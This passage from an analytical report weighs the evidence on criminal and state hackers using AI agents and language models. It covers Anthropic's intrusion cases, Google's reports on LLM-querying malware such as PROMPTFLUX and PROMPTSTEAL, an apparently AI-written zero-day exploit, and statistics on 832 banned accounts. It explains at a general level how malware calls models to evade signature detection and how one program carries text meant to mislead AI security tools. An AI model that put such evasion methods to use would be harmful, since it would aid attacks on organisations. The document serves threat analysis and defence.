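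Nor is a fast breach necessarily an AI breach. In one case, an affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Whether that is fast depends on how long a skilled person would have taken. BushidoToken (2026), in *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools*, describes rapid work inside a victim's network as a core skill of the best ransomware crews, and most of them do it by hand. (BushidoToken is a threat analyst who tracks ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

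ShinyHunters and Midnight Blizzard were both stealing data before they had AI agents, so Anthropic or an outside firm should be able to roughly compare how many victims each had per month before and after. Other things would have changed too, including the number of people involved, but a crude figure would be better than none.

If people still do a tenth of the work in an operation, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a factor of ten, however fast the agents are. In these cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money.

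The trade in stolen AI access is indirect evidence that criminals value the models. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's AI key for about three weeks of further attacks. Another group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent buyers' requests to a different model and stole the buyers' login details to resell. This evidence is also limited, because many people who buy discounted access presumably want it for ordinary work, and a hacker will use a stolen key even if it saves only a little time.

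### What outsiders can now check

Critics of the GTG-1002 report complained that it gave defenders no indicators of compromise, the traces that help them detect an intrusion. One critic quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* objected that Anthropic had instead spent the whole report on how attackers could use its AI. The September 2026 report provides indicators, including network addresses, domains, Telegram group numbers and places where the attackers stored stolen data. It also names GTG-20006's malware.

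Anthropic also gives more detail about the attackers. It publishes online aliases for several, such as "JackPoterz" for one of the Russian-speaking operators. It says that one of the students in Hunan had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Other investigators can compare details like these with their own records. But the victims are unnamed, so outsiders usually can't ask them what happened.

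The indicators have already allowed one partial check. ReversingLabs, a malware analysis company, had classified GTG-20006's malware weeks before Anthropic published. In 25 days it received five builds of one component, each with a different digital fingerprint, as one would expect if the group's agents kept rebuilding its tools. But the company said its data could not show whether AI had produced the builds, and a person could easily make five in 25 days.

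Indicators can therefore confirm that the malware existed and kept changing, but usually not that Claude changed it. Evidence of Claude's role still depends on Anthropic's logs. Indicators also lose value quickly if attackers can rebuild a file as soon as someone recognises it, so the published ones may be more useful for checking Anthropic's account than for stopping the next attack.

*Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) says that security experts largely applauded Anthropic's report and contrasted its indicators and detailed analysis with OpenAI's reporting. Martin also pointed out that Anthropic had given no overall figures for the misuse it detects.

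Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* quotes a blunter objection from an unnamed X user, who complained that Anthropic had again made claims nobody could verify and that the media had repeated them without question. Combs also mentions the wider accusation that AI companies spread alarm to show how powerful their models are. Anthropic does not appear to have replied.

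The complaint is too broad, because outsiders can look for the malware and servers, and at least one company has matched the malware to its own records. But it is fair about the claims that matter most for judging AI, such as the claim that agents did "nearly all" of the work in the token theft. Only Anthropic has the logs behind that claim, and it has an interest in how capable its models appear. Anthropic could let independent investigators read the logs of one case under a confidentiality agreement, which would settle more than publishing any number of additional indicators.

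### Familiar techniques and new flaws

Anthropic said that no operation depended on an entirely novel technique, which The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* condensed to "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". But Anthropic describes previously unknown flaws in a security product and an undocumented flaw in WordPress, widely used website software. The hacktivist used the WordPress flaw to create administrator accounts on at least four victims' sites.

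Both claims can be true, because a technique is a general method and a flaw is a particular weakness. Breaking into a website through a software flaw is a very old technique, and ATT&CK's entry for it covers both known and previously unknown flaws. Whether a flaw is known still matters to defenders, who can install a fix for one the software's maker knows about but not for an unknown one. The hacktivist's victims could have kept their software fully up to date and still lost control of their sites.

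The WordPress case also bears on OpenAI's old test of whether a model gave attackers anything beyond public sources, because the exploit worked on an undocumented flaw. How clearly the case meets that test depends on whether Claude or the hacktivist first noticed the flaw. Anthropic does not specify this, and says only that the hacktivist used Claude to develop and debug the exploit. If the hacktivist noticed the flaw, Claude's contribution was closer to the programming help in the chatbot cases, though more useful to an attacker.

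GTG-10007's agents, by contrast, proposed the flaws themselves, so AI clearly took part in the discovery, but the results outside the laboratory are less certain. Anthropic saw the group try to exploit the same types of appliance at several governments' offices but does not report that any attempt succeeded with a new flaw. This is consistent with Google's statement the same month that it had not seen fully autonomous systems find zero-days and exploit them against real targets. GTG-10007 had automated discovery and attempted exploitation, but it ran them as separate workflows, and its operators took part in some of the intrusions.

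### How much skill the attackers needed

Anthropic goes furthest when it claims that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". This could mean that one skilled person can now do the work of a team, or that an unskilled person can now do skilled work. The cases support the first meaning much better than the second.

GTG-20006 can't support the second meaning if it is part of Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments link to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. GTG-50020 had broken into companies before it turned to AI vendors. The student who had been an intern at Sangfor was close to becoming a professional. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* described two undergraduates running an exploit foundry, which makes the operation sound more amateur than it was. Anthropic said two of the operators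 were undergraduates but did not say the two ran it alone.

That leaves the hacktivist and the ShinyHunters affiliates. The hacktivist worked at a scale one person would have struggled to reach by hand, but Anthropic does not establish what the hacktivist could do before using Claude. The hacktivist had a custom scanner and a system for managing sub-agents, which suggests a capable programmer, unless Claude wrote most of that as well.

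The affiliates are the best evidence for the stronger claim, since many seem to have relied on Claude to understand networks they didn't understand themselves. The French-speaking operator left a server address, passwords and other traces exposed, but this doesn't show that the operator didn't know how to break in, since many skilled criminals have been careless about being caught. To show that AI had replaced skill, Anthropic would need a case in which someone with no record of hacking and little technical knowledge carried out a serious intrusion.

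Anthropic also warns investigators that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack. This seems right, and an investigator who finds well-made custom malware should now be slower to conclude that a government paid for it. But other clues are still useful, and Anthropic used them when it judged that JackPoterz's methods and choice of targets were consistent with Russian state espionage.

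### Which attackers have adopted agents

The claim that agents have spread to "every class of actors we investigated" covers only people who use Claude, because those are the people Anthropic investigates. A class of attackers that avoided Claude would not be in the sample.

The most successful ransomware crews may be one such class. In November 2026, BushidoToken found that affiliates of leading ransomware operations such as Akira, Qilin and Rhysida were conspicuously absent from reports about agent-based attack tools, while newer and smaller gangs were trying them. This observation limits how broadly Anthropic's claim applies, though BushidoToken was not responding to Anthropic.

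BushidoToken's explanation is that agents don't solve these crews' problems. The crews usually buy access to a company from specialist brokers, so they have little need for tools that are best at getting in. Once inside, they have to avoid round-the-clock security teams, and an unpredictable agent could give them away. Sending commands through a commercial AI service also creates logs that the police might obtain.

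The analyst names two exceptions, both involving affiliates of established ransomware operations. One reportedly spent about $4,500 on AI services, and the other spent $23,900 running intrusions through a system that used Claude Opus and Kimi, a Chinese company's model. These sums weaken BushidoToken's further argument that agents cost too much. A crew that expects a seven-figure ransom can justify spending $23,900 if the agents make success even slightly more likely. The risk of detection is a better reason for a crew to avoid using agents.

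The absence of public reports is weak evidence. BushidoToken thinks the leading crews probably do use AI, on their own machines, to write tools and phishing messages and to read through stolen documents. Such use leaves almost no trace for investigators. So these crews may have adopted AI but not agents, which would make them more like the hackers of 2024 than like GTG-20006.

### Autonomy and damage

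Anthropic arranges its cases by how much the agents did without supervision. At one end, attackers asked Claude for help with programming. In the middle, people chose each target and had Claude carry out the operation, as GTG-20006 did for most of its work. At the other end, agents used by GTG-50020, the hacktivist and the ShinyHunters affiliates attacked several victims at once for hours or days with little human input.

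Anthropic warns against treating this as a scale of harm, and says that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step, though it does not identify them. Thirteen of GTG-10007's agents collected documents on a schedule with no person involved, which is about as autonomous as anything in the report, but the documents included public American military and government material. The human-directed theft of drone technology from companies supplying a country at war was far more damaging.

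An attack's autonomy is better evidence of what agents can do reliably than the damage it causes, which shows what the attackers managed to reach. An agent that works alone for a day has shown that it can persist and recover from errors, even if it steals nothing of value. A disastrous breach in which a person directs Claude one command at a time shows less about the model, because the person may have made the difficult decisions.

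Autonomy still affects total harm, because it reduces the effort each attempt takes. Anthropic expects attackers to go after more targets, including ones that were previously not worth the effort, and to give each one less attention. The attacks on 30 AI companies in four days are an early example. If this is right, much of the added damage will fall on small organisations, many of which have nobody monitoring their networks and are unlikely to call in an investigator afterwards.

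## Malware that queries a language model, and an exploit written with one

Most of Anthropic's evidence about its intrusion cases is in logs that only Anthropic can read. Malware is easier to check, because once a program turns up on a victim's computer or on VirusTotal, other analysts can examine what it does. Since November 2025, Google has described a series of such programs. Some call a language model while they run, and others contain signs that a model helped to write them.

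The samples show that criminals and at least one state hacking group have put AI into their tools. But most of the early ones did little that ordinary malware couldn't do, and code seldom shows whether an attack succeeded. The best evidence of AI's hacking ability among them is an exploit from May 2026 for a previously unknown flaw. A model very probably wrote the exploit, but it is much less certain that a model found the flaw.

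### How malware can call a model

With ordinary malware, a programmer decides in advance which files it will copy and writes the commands to copy them. In malware that queries a language model, the programmer replaces some of those commands with a plain-language request and adds an API key. When the malware runs, it sends the request to the model over the internet, then runs whatever code or commands the model returns.

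Malware that has a language model write its harmful code afresh on each computer could get past antivirus software that relies on signatures, which are fixed patterns taken from known malicious files. The new code would have no fixed pattern to match. An analyst who later finds the malware file may never see the code that ran.

Arete, a firm that responds to computer break-ins, traces the first malware that changes itself to the early 1990s. Those programs mostly changed the encryption or disguise around the same functions, whereas a language model could in principle write new functions.

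The method also gives defenders new things to look for. The request and the code that contacts the model stay in the file, so a security company can write a signature for them. The program has to connect to an AI service, which is unusual for software such as a screen recorder. If the service cancels the key, every copy that uses that key stops getting answers.

Many security products also watch what programs do, and copying a folder of documents to an unfamiliar server looks suspicious whoever wrote the commands. McBroom (2026), in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, concluded that AI changes how malicious code is written, not how it executes, and that existing behavioural tools catch it. McBroom works at Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which sells such tools. TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* similarly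 advised defenders to replace signature-based tools with software that detects unusual activity.

### Five programs from 2025

In its November 2025 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five programs with what it called novel AI capabilities.

| Program | What it does | Role of AI | Google's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Hides behind a fake installer and tries to spread to other drives | Gemini supplies new versions of its code | Experimental |
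| PROMPTSTEAL | Steals documents and details of the computer | A Qwen model supplies its commands | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Steals programmers' access tokens | AI tools on the victim's computer search for more secrets | Observed in operations |
| FRUITSHELL | Gives an attacker remote control | Built-in text is meant to mislead AI-based security tools | Observed in operations |
| PROMPTLOCK | Copies and encrypts files | A model writes its scripts as it runs | Experimental |

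Only PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT had appeared in real operations and used a model to perform some of their functions. FRUITSHELL does not need a model, and it matters mainly because it suggests that attackers expect defenders to use AI.

PROMPTFLUX had the most ambitious design. Its author wanted Gemini to keep supplying code that antivirus software would not recognise, and intended one version to have Gemini rewrite the whole program every hour. But the author had disabled the function that would have replaced the old code with the new, and had limited how often the program could contact Gemini. Google concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and could not compromise a victim's device or network. Google could not identify the author, though the file names resembled those that financially motivated criminals use.

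PROMPTFLUX also requested the newest release of its chosen Gemini model. This would have kept it running when Google retired an older release, but presumably also exposed it to any new safeguards. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind the malware and strengthened Gemini to refuse such requests. PROMPTFLUX is good evidence of what its author wanted to build, but it provides almost none that the method works.

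QUIETVAULT made more practical use of AI. It stole tokens for GitHub and NPM, a service that distributes JavaScript code, then used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for other secrets, so the attacker needed no API key. If the tool relied on a hosted model, the model's developer might have seen only activity that looked like a customer searching their own files. It is unclear how much the model added, since programs such as TruffleHog can find many leaked credentials without one.

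### PROMPTSTEAL in Ukraine

Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, discovered PROMPTSTEAL independently and called it LAMEHUG. The Hacker News (2025) wrote that the team found it after receiving reports on 10 July 2025 about suspicious emails to government bodies. The senders used compromised accounts and posed as ministry officials. CERT-UA published *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025) a week later. According to Security Affairs' *LameHug*, the team found two variants that stole data in different ways.

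The program looked like an image generator, but in the background it sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. It ran the commands the model returned without checking them, then sent the results to the attackers' server. Google thought the attackers had probably stolen the tokens they used to access Hugging Face. Google also saw newer samples that were better disguised, so someone was evidently still improving the program.

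CERT-UA linked the campaign with medium confidence to APT28, the Russian group that OpenAI's first report covered under the name Forest Blizzard. Google and MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) both attribute it to APT28 without stating a level of confidence. Google may have had its own evidence, but someone reading only these later accounts would not know that CERT-UA had only medium confidence.

PROMPTSTEAL is the best evidence in Google's list that a state group used such malware against real targets, because two organisations examined it and CERT-UA had the emails that delivered it. The malware used the model to produce commands for listing the computer's hardware, processes and network details, and for copying office documents into one folder. A competent Windows administrator could write those commands in a few minutes, so PROMPTSTEAL is poor evidence of uplift. The commands would also have been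 more reliable if the attackers had written them into the program in advance, because a model can return a command that fails.

The hackers may have left the commands out of the program to make it harder to recognise. They may also have been experimenting. Google did not report how often the model's commands worked or how many documents the hackers took.

### A university experiment among the malware

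Researchers at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering built PROMPTLOCK to show that a language model could direct ransomware. The doctoral candidate Md Raz was the lead author of their paper. The researchers uploaded a prototype to VirusTotal while testing it, and the security firm ESET found it there. ESET at first mistook it for an active threat, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*.

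ESET's mistake is understandable. A sample shows what a program can do, but not who made it or why, and a researcher's working demonstration may look exactly like a criminal's early version. Google's table correctly described PROMPTLOCK as a proof of concept but did not mention the university. NYU Tandon then presented Google's findings as confirmation that attackers were making similar malware. Only the other four programs could be evidence of that, because PROMPTLOCK was the university's own work.

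The same confusion could affect many other samples. McBroom collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found that only 12, about 3%, had appeared on computers protected by Palo Alto Networks' main endpoint product. The rest had appeared only on VirusTotal and in sandboxes, the isolated systems where analysts run suspicious files. McBroom concluded that most of the collection consisted of proofs of concept, security tests and researchers' submissions.

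The true share of samples that reached victims could be higher than 3%, because Palo Alto Networks sees only its own customers. It said it had blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to them, but it could not have counted attempts it failed to notice. The collection is also broad, and includes malware that only uses the names of AI brands. Even so, an AI-related sample on VirusTotal with no victim and no delivery email is more likely to be a test than an attack.

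### A "new operational phase" of experiments

In November 2025, Google wrote that attackers were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations" and that this marked "a new operational phase of AI abuse". The same report described the malware as "still nascent" and some of the techniques as experimental. These statements are compatible if one or two cases are enough to begin a new phase. But the opening summary gave both PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL as examples of the shift, and PROMPTFLUX was not being used in active operations.

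A shorter announcement by Google (2025) on the same day more carefully described attackers as "experimenting with novel AI-enabled operations". News coverage was often less careful. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) presented both PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL as malware that changes its behaviour during an attack, although Google had seen PROMPTFLUX only in development or testing.

Other coverage was too dismissive. Ars Technica's *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025) also described the malware in its headline as easily detected. But Google had seen three of the five families used in operations, and it had not said that AI developed the malware. Its table mainly described how the programs used AI while running.

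The security researcher Kevin Beaumont told Ars Technica that the malware samples were not a credible threat. Marcus Hutchins, a malware analyst, objected that PROMPTFLUX's developer had assumed Gemini would know how to evade antivirus software. Tony Gee made the same objection in Assured Intelligence (2025): "Gemini doesn't know how to evade AV. So in short, PromptFlux doesn't work".

This objection is strong against PROMPTFLUX, which Google said could not compromise a device. A general request for undetectable code gives the model no information about which security products the victim uses or whether the last attempt worked. An agent that could test each version against real security products and try again would not have this problem. By 2026, the agents that rebuilt GTG-20006's malware were doing something close to that.

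The claim that the programs were easy to detect has less support. Martin Kraemer of the security training company KnowBe4 told Assured Intelligence that more than a third of leading scanners on VirusTotal recognised PROMPTLOCK, and more than half recognised QUIETVAULT. On those figures, many scanners missed each program. The figures are also weak evidence of how well a real computer would be protected, because security software there can watch what a program does as well as examine its file.

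Google accepted that some strains were ineffective but warned that this could change, according to ITPro's *Google says you shouldn't worry about AI malware*. Its disagreement with Beaumont was mostly about how much an early, clumsy attempt should worry people. Beaumont judged the tools attackers had after three years of generative AI, while Google was trying to predict what they would build next.

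### HONESTCUE and COINBAIT

Google Threat Intelligence Group took a calmer tone in February 2026, writing that it had not yet seen state hackers or propagandists achieve breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat. It described more experiments, including HONESTCUE, which it first observed in September 2025.

HONESTCUE uses Gemini to write a small program that downloads and runs other malware. It runs that program in memory without saving it to disk. Google thought a single person or small group with limited skills was responsible, partly because one VirusTotal user had submitted many slightly different samples. It judged the malware to be at the proof-of-concept stage and did not link it to any known group.

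The requests HONESTCUE sends to Gemini are hard for AI companies to recognize as malicious because they ask for code that downloads and runs a file, as plenty of legitimate software does. Google acknowledged that its systems would probably not treat the request as malicious without the surrounding malware. An AI developer could therefore have the entire exchange in its logs and not recognize the attack, though an analyst with the malware would immediately see what the request was for.

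Google's reports describe HONESTCUE inconsistently. The May 2026 edition says that it requested ways to disguise its own code in VBScript, a Windows scripting language. In February, Google had said that HONESTCUE requested code in C# and did not use the model to update itself. The May description closely matches what Google had written about PROMPTFLUX, so it is probably a mix-up, which someone with the malware samples could check.

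AI was involved only in building COINBAIT, a phishing kit that imitated a major cryptocurrency exchange to steal customers' logins. Google linked part of its use to a financially motivated group. The code contained components and image links from Lovable, a service that builds websites from written descriptions, along with unusually wordy progress messages. The Lovable components are much better evidence of AI use than the messages, because a person can write wordy messages but has little reason to include components from a website builder they did not use.

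Google also investigated Xanthorox, a toolkit that its sellers advertised as a private, custom-built AI for hacking, but it ran on several commercial and third-party AI products, including Gemini. Criminals' advertisements are therefore weak evidence of which models criminals have.

### A phone program with a better use for a model

PROMPTSPY, which ESET first identified, is a backdoor that gives an attacker continuing access to an Android phone. It sends Gemini a goal and a description of what is on the screen. Gemini returns the position of a tap or swipe, which the program then simulates.

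Early public accounts said that PROMPTSPY used Gemini to keep itself in the phone's list of recent apps. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined the malware in May 2026 and found that its code kept the goal separate from the main prompt, so the attackers could probably give it other tasks. The attackers could also change its Gemini keys and control servers remotely. This partly protects them from losing access to a hosted model, because cancelling one key would no longer permanently disable every copy.

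The model is more clearly useful in PROMPTSPY than in PROMPTSTEAL. Menus differ between phones, so an instruction to tap a fixed point will often miss, while a model can find the right button on a screen the programmer never saw. PROMPTSPY's other tricks do not depend on a model. For instance, it covers the "Uninstall" button with an invisible layer so that tapping the button does nothing.

Google presented PROMPTSPY as a sign of a shift towards autonomous attacks, but identified no victims. It said it had found no apps containing PROMPTSPY on Google Play and had disabled the assets behind it. The code shows that its developers built a loop between a phone and a model, but not that they used it in a successful attack.

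The same report covered CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two pieces of malware that suspected Russian hackers used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain a lot of irrelevant code, probably written by a model, that makes them look harmless. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. CANFAIL has comments explaining that certain blocks of code do nothing. These comments are convincing evidence of AI use but not of much skill, since they suggest that the hackers asked a model for filler and did not remove its explanations.

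These samples also provide little evidence about the most capable models. PROMPTSTEAL used a fairly small open model, PROMPTFLUX was set up for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and PROMPTSPY used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Flash and Flash-Lite are Google's faster, cheaper models. Such models suit malware that needs short answers quickly, but what these programs requested is a poor measure of what AI can contribute to hacking.

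### The zero-day exploit of May 2026

The exploit that Google disclosed in May 2026 came from criminals working together on a mass attack. It was a Python script that targeted a popular open-source tool for administering systems through a web browser. Google did not name the tool.

The script let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication, the extra check (often a code from a phone) that follows a password. The attacker still needed a valid username and password, which makes the flaw less useful against any single organisation. This requirement matters less in a mass attack, because criminals already trade huge numbers of stolen passwords, which the second check often makes useless.

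Google thought a model had written the script because it contained a lot of explanatory text, detailed help menus, very tidy textbook formatting and a made-up CVSS score, the standard rating of a flaw's severity. Security organisations assign these scores to known flaws, and nobody had yet reported this one. The made-up score is stronger evidence than the other features, because it is hard to explain unless a model produced it. Criminals can write tidy code themselves, and those who share tools have some reason to explain them.

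Google described this as the first time it had identified a threat actor using a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. But it also wrote that the criminals had planned to use the exploit and that its early discovery may have prevented them. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that errors in the criminals' implementation probably also interfered with successful use. The software's maker has since released a fix.

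The exploit was "working" in the sense that it targeted a real flaw and could in principle get past the check. Its errors suggest that the criminals had not tested it properly, and Google does not report that they used it to break into any system. It is still more serious than PROMPTFLUX, because every organisation using the tool was exposed until the fix came out.

### Writing an exploit and finding a flaw

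Google had high confidence that a model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, but its published evidence is much stronger for the writing. A person could have found the flaw by reading the tool's code, described it to a model and asked for a script. That script would have had the same help menus and probably the same invented score.

Google inferred from the type of flaw that a language model had helped find it. The tool's developer had written in an exception to a rule that wrongly treated something as trusted. Automated scanners often miss such mistakes because the program does not crash or mishandle data in an obvious way. A language model can detect that the exception contradicts the rule's purpose. The argument is reasonable, but experienced people find such mistakes the same way.

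Bayes' rule shows how far each piece of evidence *E* should move an investigator:

odds after = odds before × P(*E* | a model found the flaw) / P(*E* | a person found it)

If people who find flaws usually have a model write the exploit, the script's style is about equally likely whether a person or a model found the flaw. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the style is almost no evidence of who found it. The kind of flaw is slightly better evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that logic mistakes like this one make up 60% of the flaws models find in such software and 30% of the flaws people find. An investigator who started at even odds that a model found the flaw would then reach two to one, or about 67%. The investigator would reach 95% only if logic mistakes were 19 times as common among the flaws models find as among those people find.

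Google may have had other evidence that it did not publish, such as messages between the criminals. Without that evidence, a safer summary than Google's is that a model probably wrote the exploit and may have found the flaw. A log of the criminals' conversation with the model could show what the model did, but Google did not believe they had used Gemini, so another developer would hold the log, if one exists. Anthropic's hacktivist case leaves a similar question open about a WordPress flaw, even though Anthropic had the logs.

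Google did have evidence from accounts that state hackers had used AI for related work. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse publicly catalogued flaws and check exploits for them. Google thought the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. Other hackers tried a plug-in for Claude that draws on more than 85,000 past cases from a Chinese vulnerability-reporting platform to make the model examine code more like an expert. These cases make AI-assisted discovery by criminals more plausible, but they do not show who found the flaw in the administration tool.

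### Exposed servers and exploits for patched flaws

Some of the most informative evidence in Google's autumn 2026 reports came from whole servers that attackers had left exposed. A server can hold an attacker's tools, settings and stolen data together, which makes it easier to connect a program to real victims.

One such server, which CyberInsider described in September, ran a reconnaissance platform called Recon. The server also held files of instructions and memory for agents. The platform later became a dashboard for sorting and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. In a separate intrusion, an attacker took over an organisation's cloud systems and used them to run agents that scanned for weaknesses and collected passwords. The agents fixed errors and changed network addresses as they worked. The attacker built and launched the operation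 in less than six hours, and it compromised thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations.

In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said that attackers' operations had benefited from AI. Defenders can sensibly work on the assumption that all attackers use AI, but his remarks don't show how many do or how much they have gained.

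Google Threat Intelligence Group gave its report of 16 November 2026 a stronger title, "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". The main new case was exploit_agent, a system Google found on another exposed server. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) explains that the system compares popular web applications before and after a security update, looks for the flaw that the update fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws without a human in the loop.

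This is consistent with Google's statement two months earlier that it had seen no fully autonomous attacks using zero-days, because exploit_agent looks for flaws that already have fixes. Each fix shows where to look, and security researchers have long compared updates by hand to find such flaws.

The server also held data stolen from victims, and other evidence suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. This makes exploit_agent better evidence of real attacks than PROMPTFLUX or HONESTCUE. But the server also contained ordinary tools for guessing passwords and controlling hacked websites, and the operator could have used those to steal some or all of the data. A Russian-language note in the settings described exploit_agent as a "pilot". Markovic does not say how many websites exploit_agent broke into by itself.

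Google's promotion of the report was less cautious. *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) carried the headline "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and advertised a Google product that defends against them. Google's interest in selling the product does not make the finding false, but it is a reason to rely more on Google's description of the server's contents, which was given in some detail, than on the headline.

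The November report also covered attackers who use free, open-source agents designed for authorised security testing, including ARTEX, PentAGI and HexStrike AI. Google found that these agents can exploit simple flaws and adjust their tactics to a target's responses. But they "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. Several criminal groups and suspected Chinese spies were trying these tools.

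Counts of new exploits are harder to interpret. According to Markovic, Google found that disclosed flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. It counted 22 zero-day exploits in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may well have contributed, but the totals do not separate AI-written exploits from others, and one month is a short period to compare with a yearly average. Google also warned of many AI-written exploits that don't work as claimed, which waste defenders' time without giving attackers a way in.

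For most organisations, exploit_agent matters mainly because it could shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attack on those who haven't installed it. A company that updates its website's software once a month is already taking a risk, and that risk grows if an attacker can have a working exploit within hours of a fix's release.

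## Statistics on 832 banned accounts

Anthropic hand-picked the few intrusion cases in its September 2026 report. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its figures are the best public evidence of what a large group of hackers asked one company's models to do. The study's most striking finding is that riskier attackers made up a growing share of the total, but the evidence for this is much weaker because better detection could also explain the increase.

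### From a banned account to a row of data

Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators found the accounts. The company banned others for hacking in the same period, but the researchers kept only those with enough detail to compare with ATT&CK. They summarized each account's activity, extracted the tactics and techniques from the summary, and matched them to entries in the ATT&CK catalogue. A tactic in ATT&CK is an attacker's aim at some stage, such as avoiding detection, and a technique is one way of achieving it. The matching produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

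Each observation is probably one technique recorded once for one account, because the total averages 16.7 observations per account and the median account used 16 different techniques. If so, an afternoon's experiment and a month of break-ins could count equally. One piece of malware can also produce several observations if it disguises its code, collects files and sends them to a server, so the total does not measure the number of attacks.

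The study included only accounts with enough detail, which probably affected the results. Of the 832 accounts, 80% had misused Claude Code, whereas the hackers in the early OpenAI and Google reviews mostly used chatbots. Much of that change must be real, since coding agents barely existed in early 2024. But a developer also sees more of an attack when an agent carries it out, so Claude Code accounts were more likely to qualify for the study.

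### A score that adds

The researchers gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

score = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30)

The threat part covers how clear the user's malicious intent was, how skilled they seemed, what other intelligence Anthropic had on them, and how they tried to avoid detection. Claude grades the skill based on the account's prompts and use of tools. The vulnerability part measures the model's contribution, with more points for the API and coding agents because they can automate actions. The impact part combines scores from safety classifiers with investigators' judgement of the harm that AI's involvement caused or could have caused.

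Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the product is zero if any of them is zero. They do this because an attack that lacks something essential will fail. Guru and colleagues added the parts instead because they wanted to know which accounts deserved defenders' attention, even when one part was absent or unclear.

Suppose someone with obvious criminal intent gets Claude to write working malware, but nobody has seen it used. If the case scored 30, 30 and 0, the scores would add up to 60 but multiply to zero. Anthropic has good reason to prefer the sum, since it wants to catch the malware's author before there is a victim. But the researchers acknowledge that the scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict success. A 60 doesn't mean that an attack has a 60% chance of succeeding, or even that it is more likely to succeed than one from an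 account that scored 50. GTG-1002 scored the full 100 although it failed to break into most of its targets.

The score doesn't measure uplift either, since the study had no control group. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) comes closer to what most people would expect of a risk score. It used human experts, and language models playing experts, to translate AI models' results on hacking tests into inputs for risk models. It then combined the estimates by simulation and found that AI made attacks faster and more effective and let them reach more targets. But those results rest on experts' estimates, while Anthropic's study at least starts from what attackers did.

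### Mostly malware, seldom lateral movement

| What the accounts used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Bypassing or disabling security tools | about 55% |
| Hiding malicious code inside legitimate programs | 30.3% |
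| Lateral movement | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. Fewer than 12 accounts used it with the remote-access services that intruders often exploit to move between machines. Attacks on cloud systems and on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions across a network, were also less common than in real intrusions.

The figure for lateral movement may be low for reasons other than Claude's ability. Many attackers never get into a network. Others may have preferred to do that work by hand, or Claude may have refused to help. Anthropic may also have banned some accounts while their owners were still preparing. Quick bans keep later activity out of the data, which makes the whole group look less advanced.

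The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had a mean score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues found that lateral movement distinguished high-scoring accounts better than any other technique. They concluded that the riskiest attackers stand out by using AI for hands-on work inside a victim's network. This is plausible, but part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Investigators count actual or potential harm under impact, and there is more of it to count when an intruder is already moving through a network. To that extent, the gap only reflects Anthropic's practice of giving higher scores to activities it considers more harmful.

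The technique counts also combine advice and code with actions Claude took itself, though these differ greatly as evidence of what models can do. Anthropic shared an earlier version of the data with the telecommunications company Verizon for its annual study of data breaches. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), that version counted a technique whether someone had Claude write code for it or Claude carried it out as an agent.

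GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. The researchers thought it stood out because its scaffolding let Claude link the stages of an attack and decide what to try next. ATT&CK had no entry for that, and Anthropic was discussing possible additions with MITRE.

### Skill was a weak guide to the score

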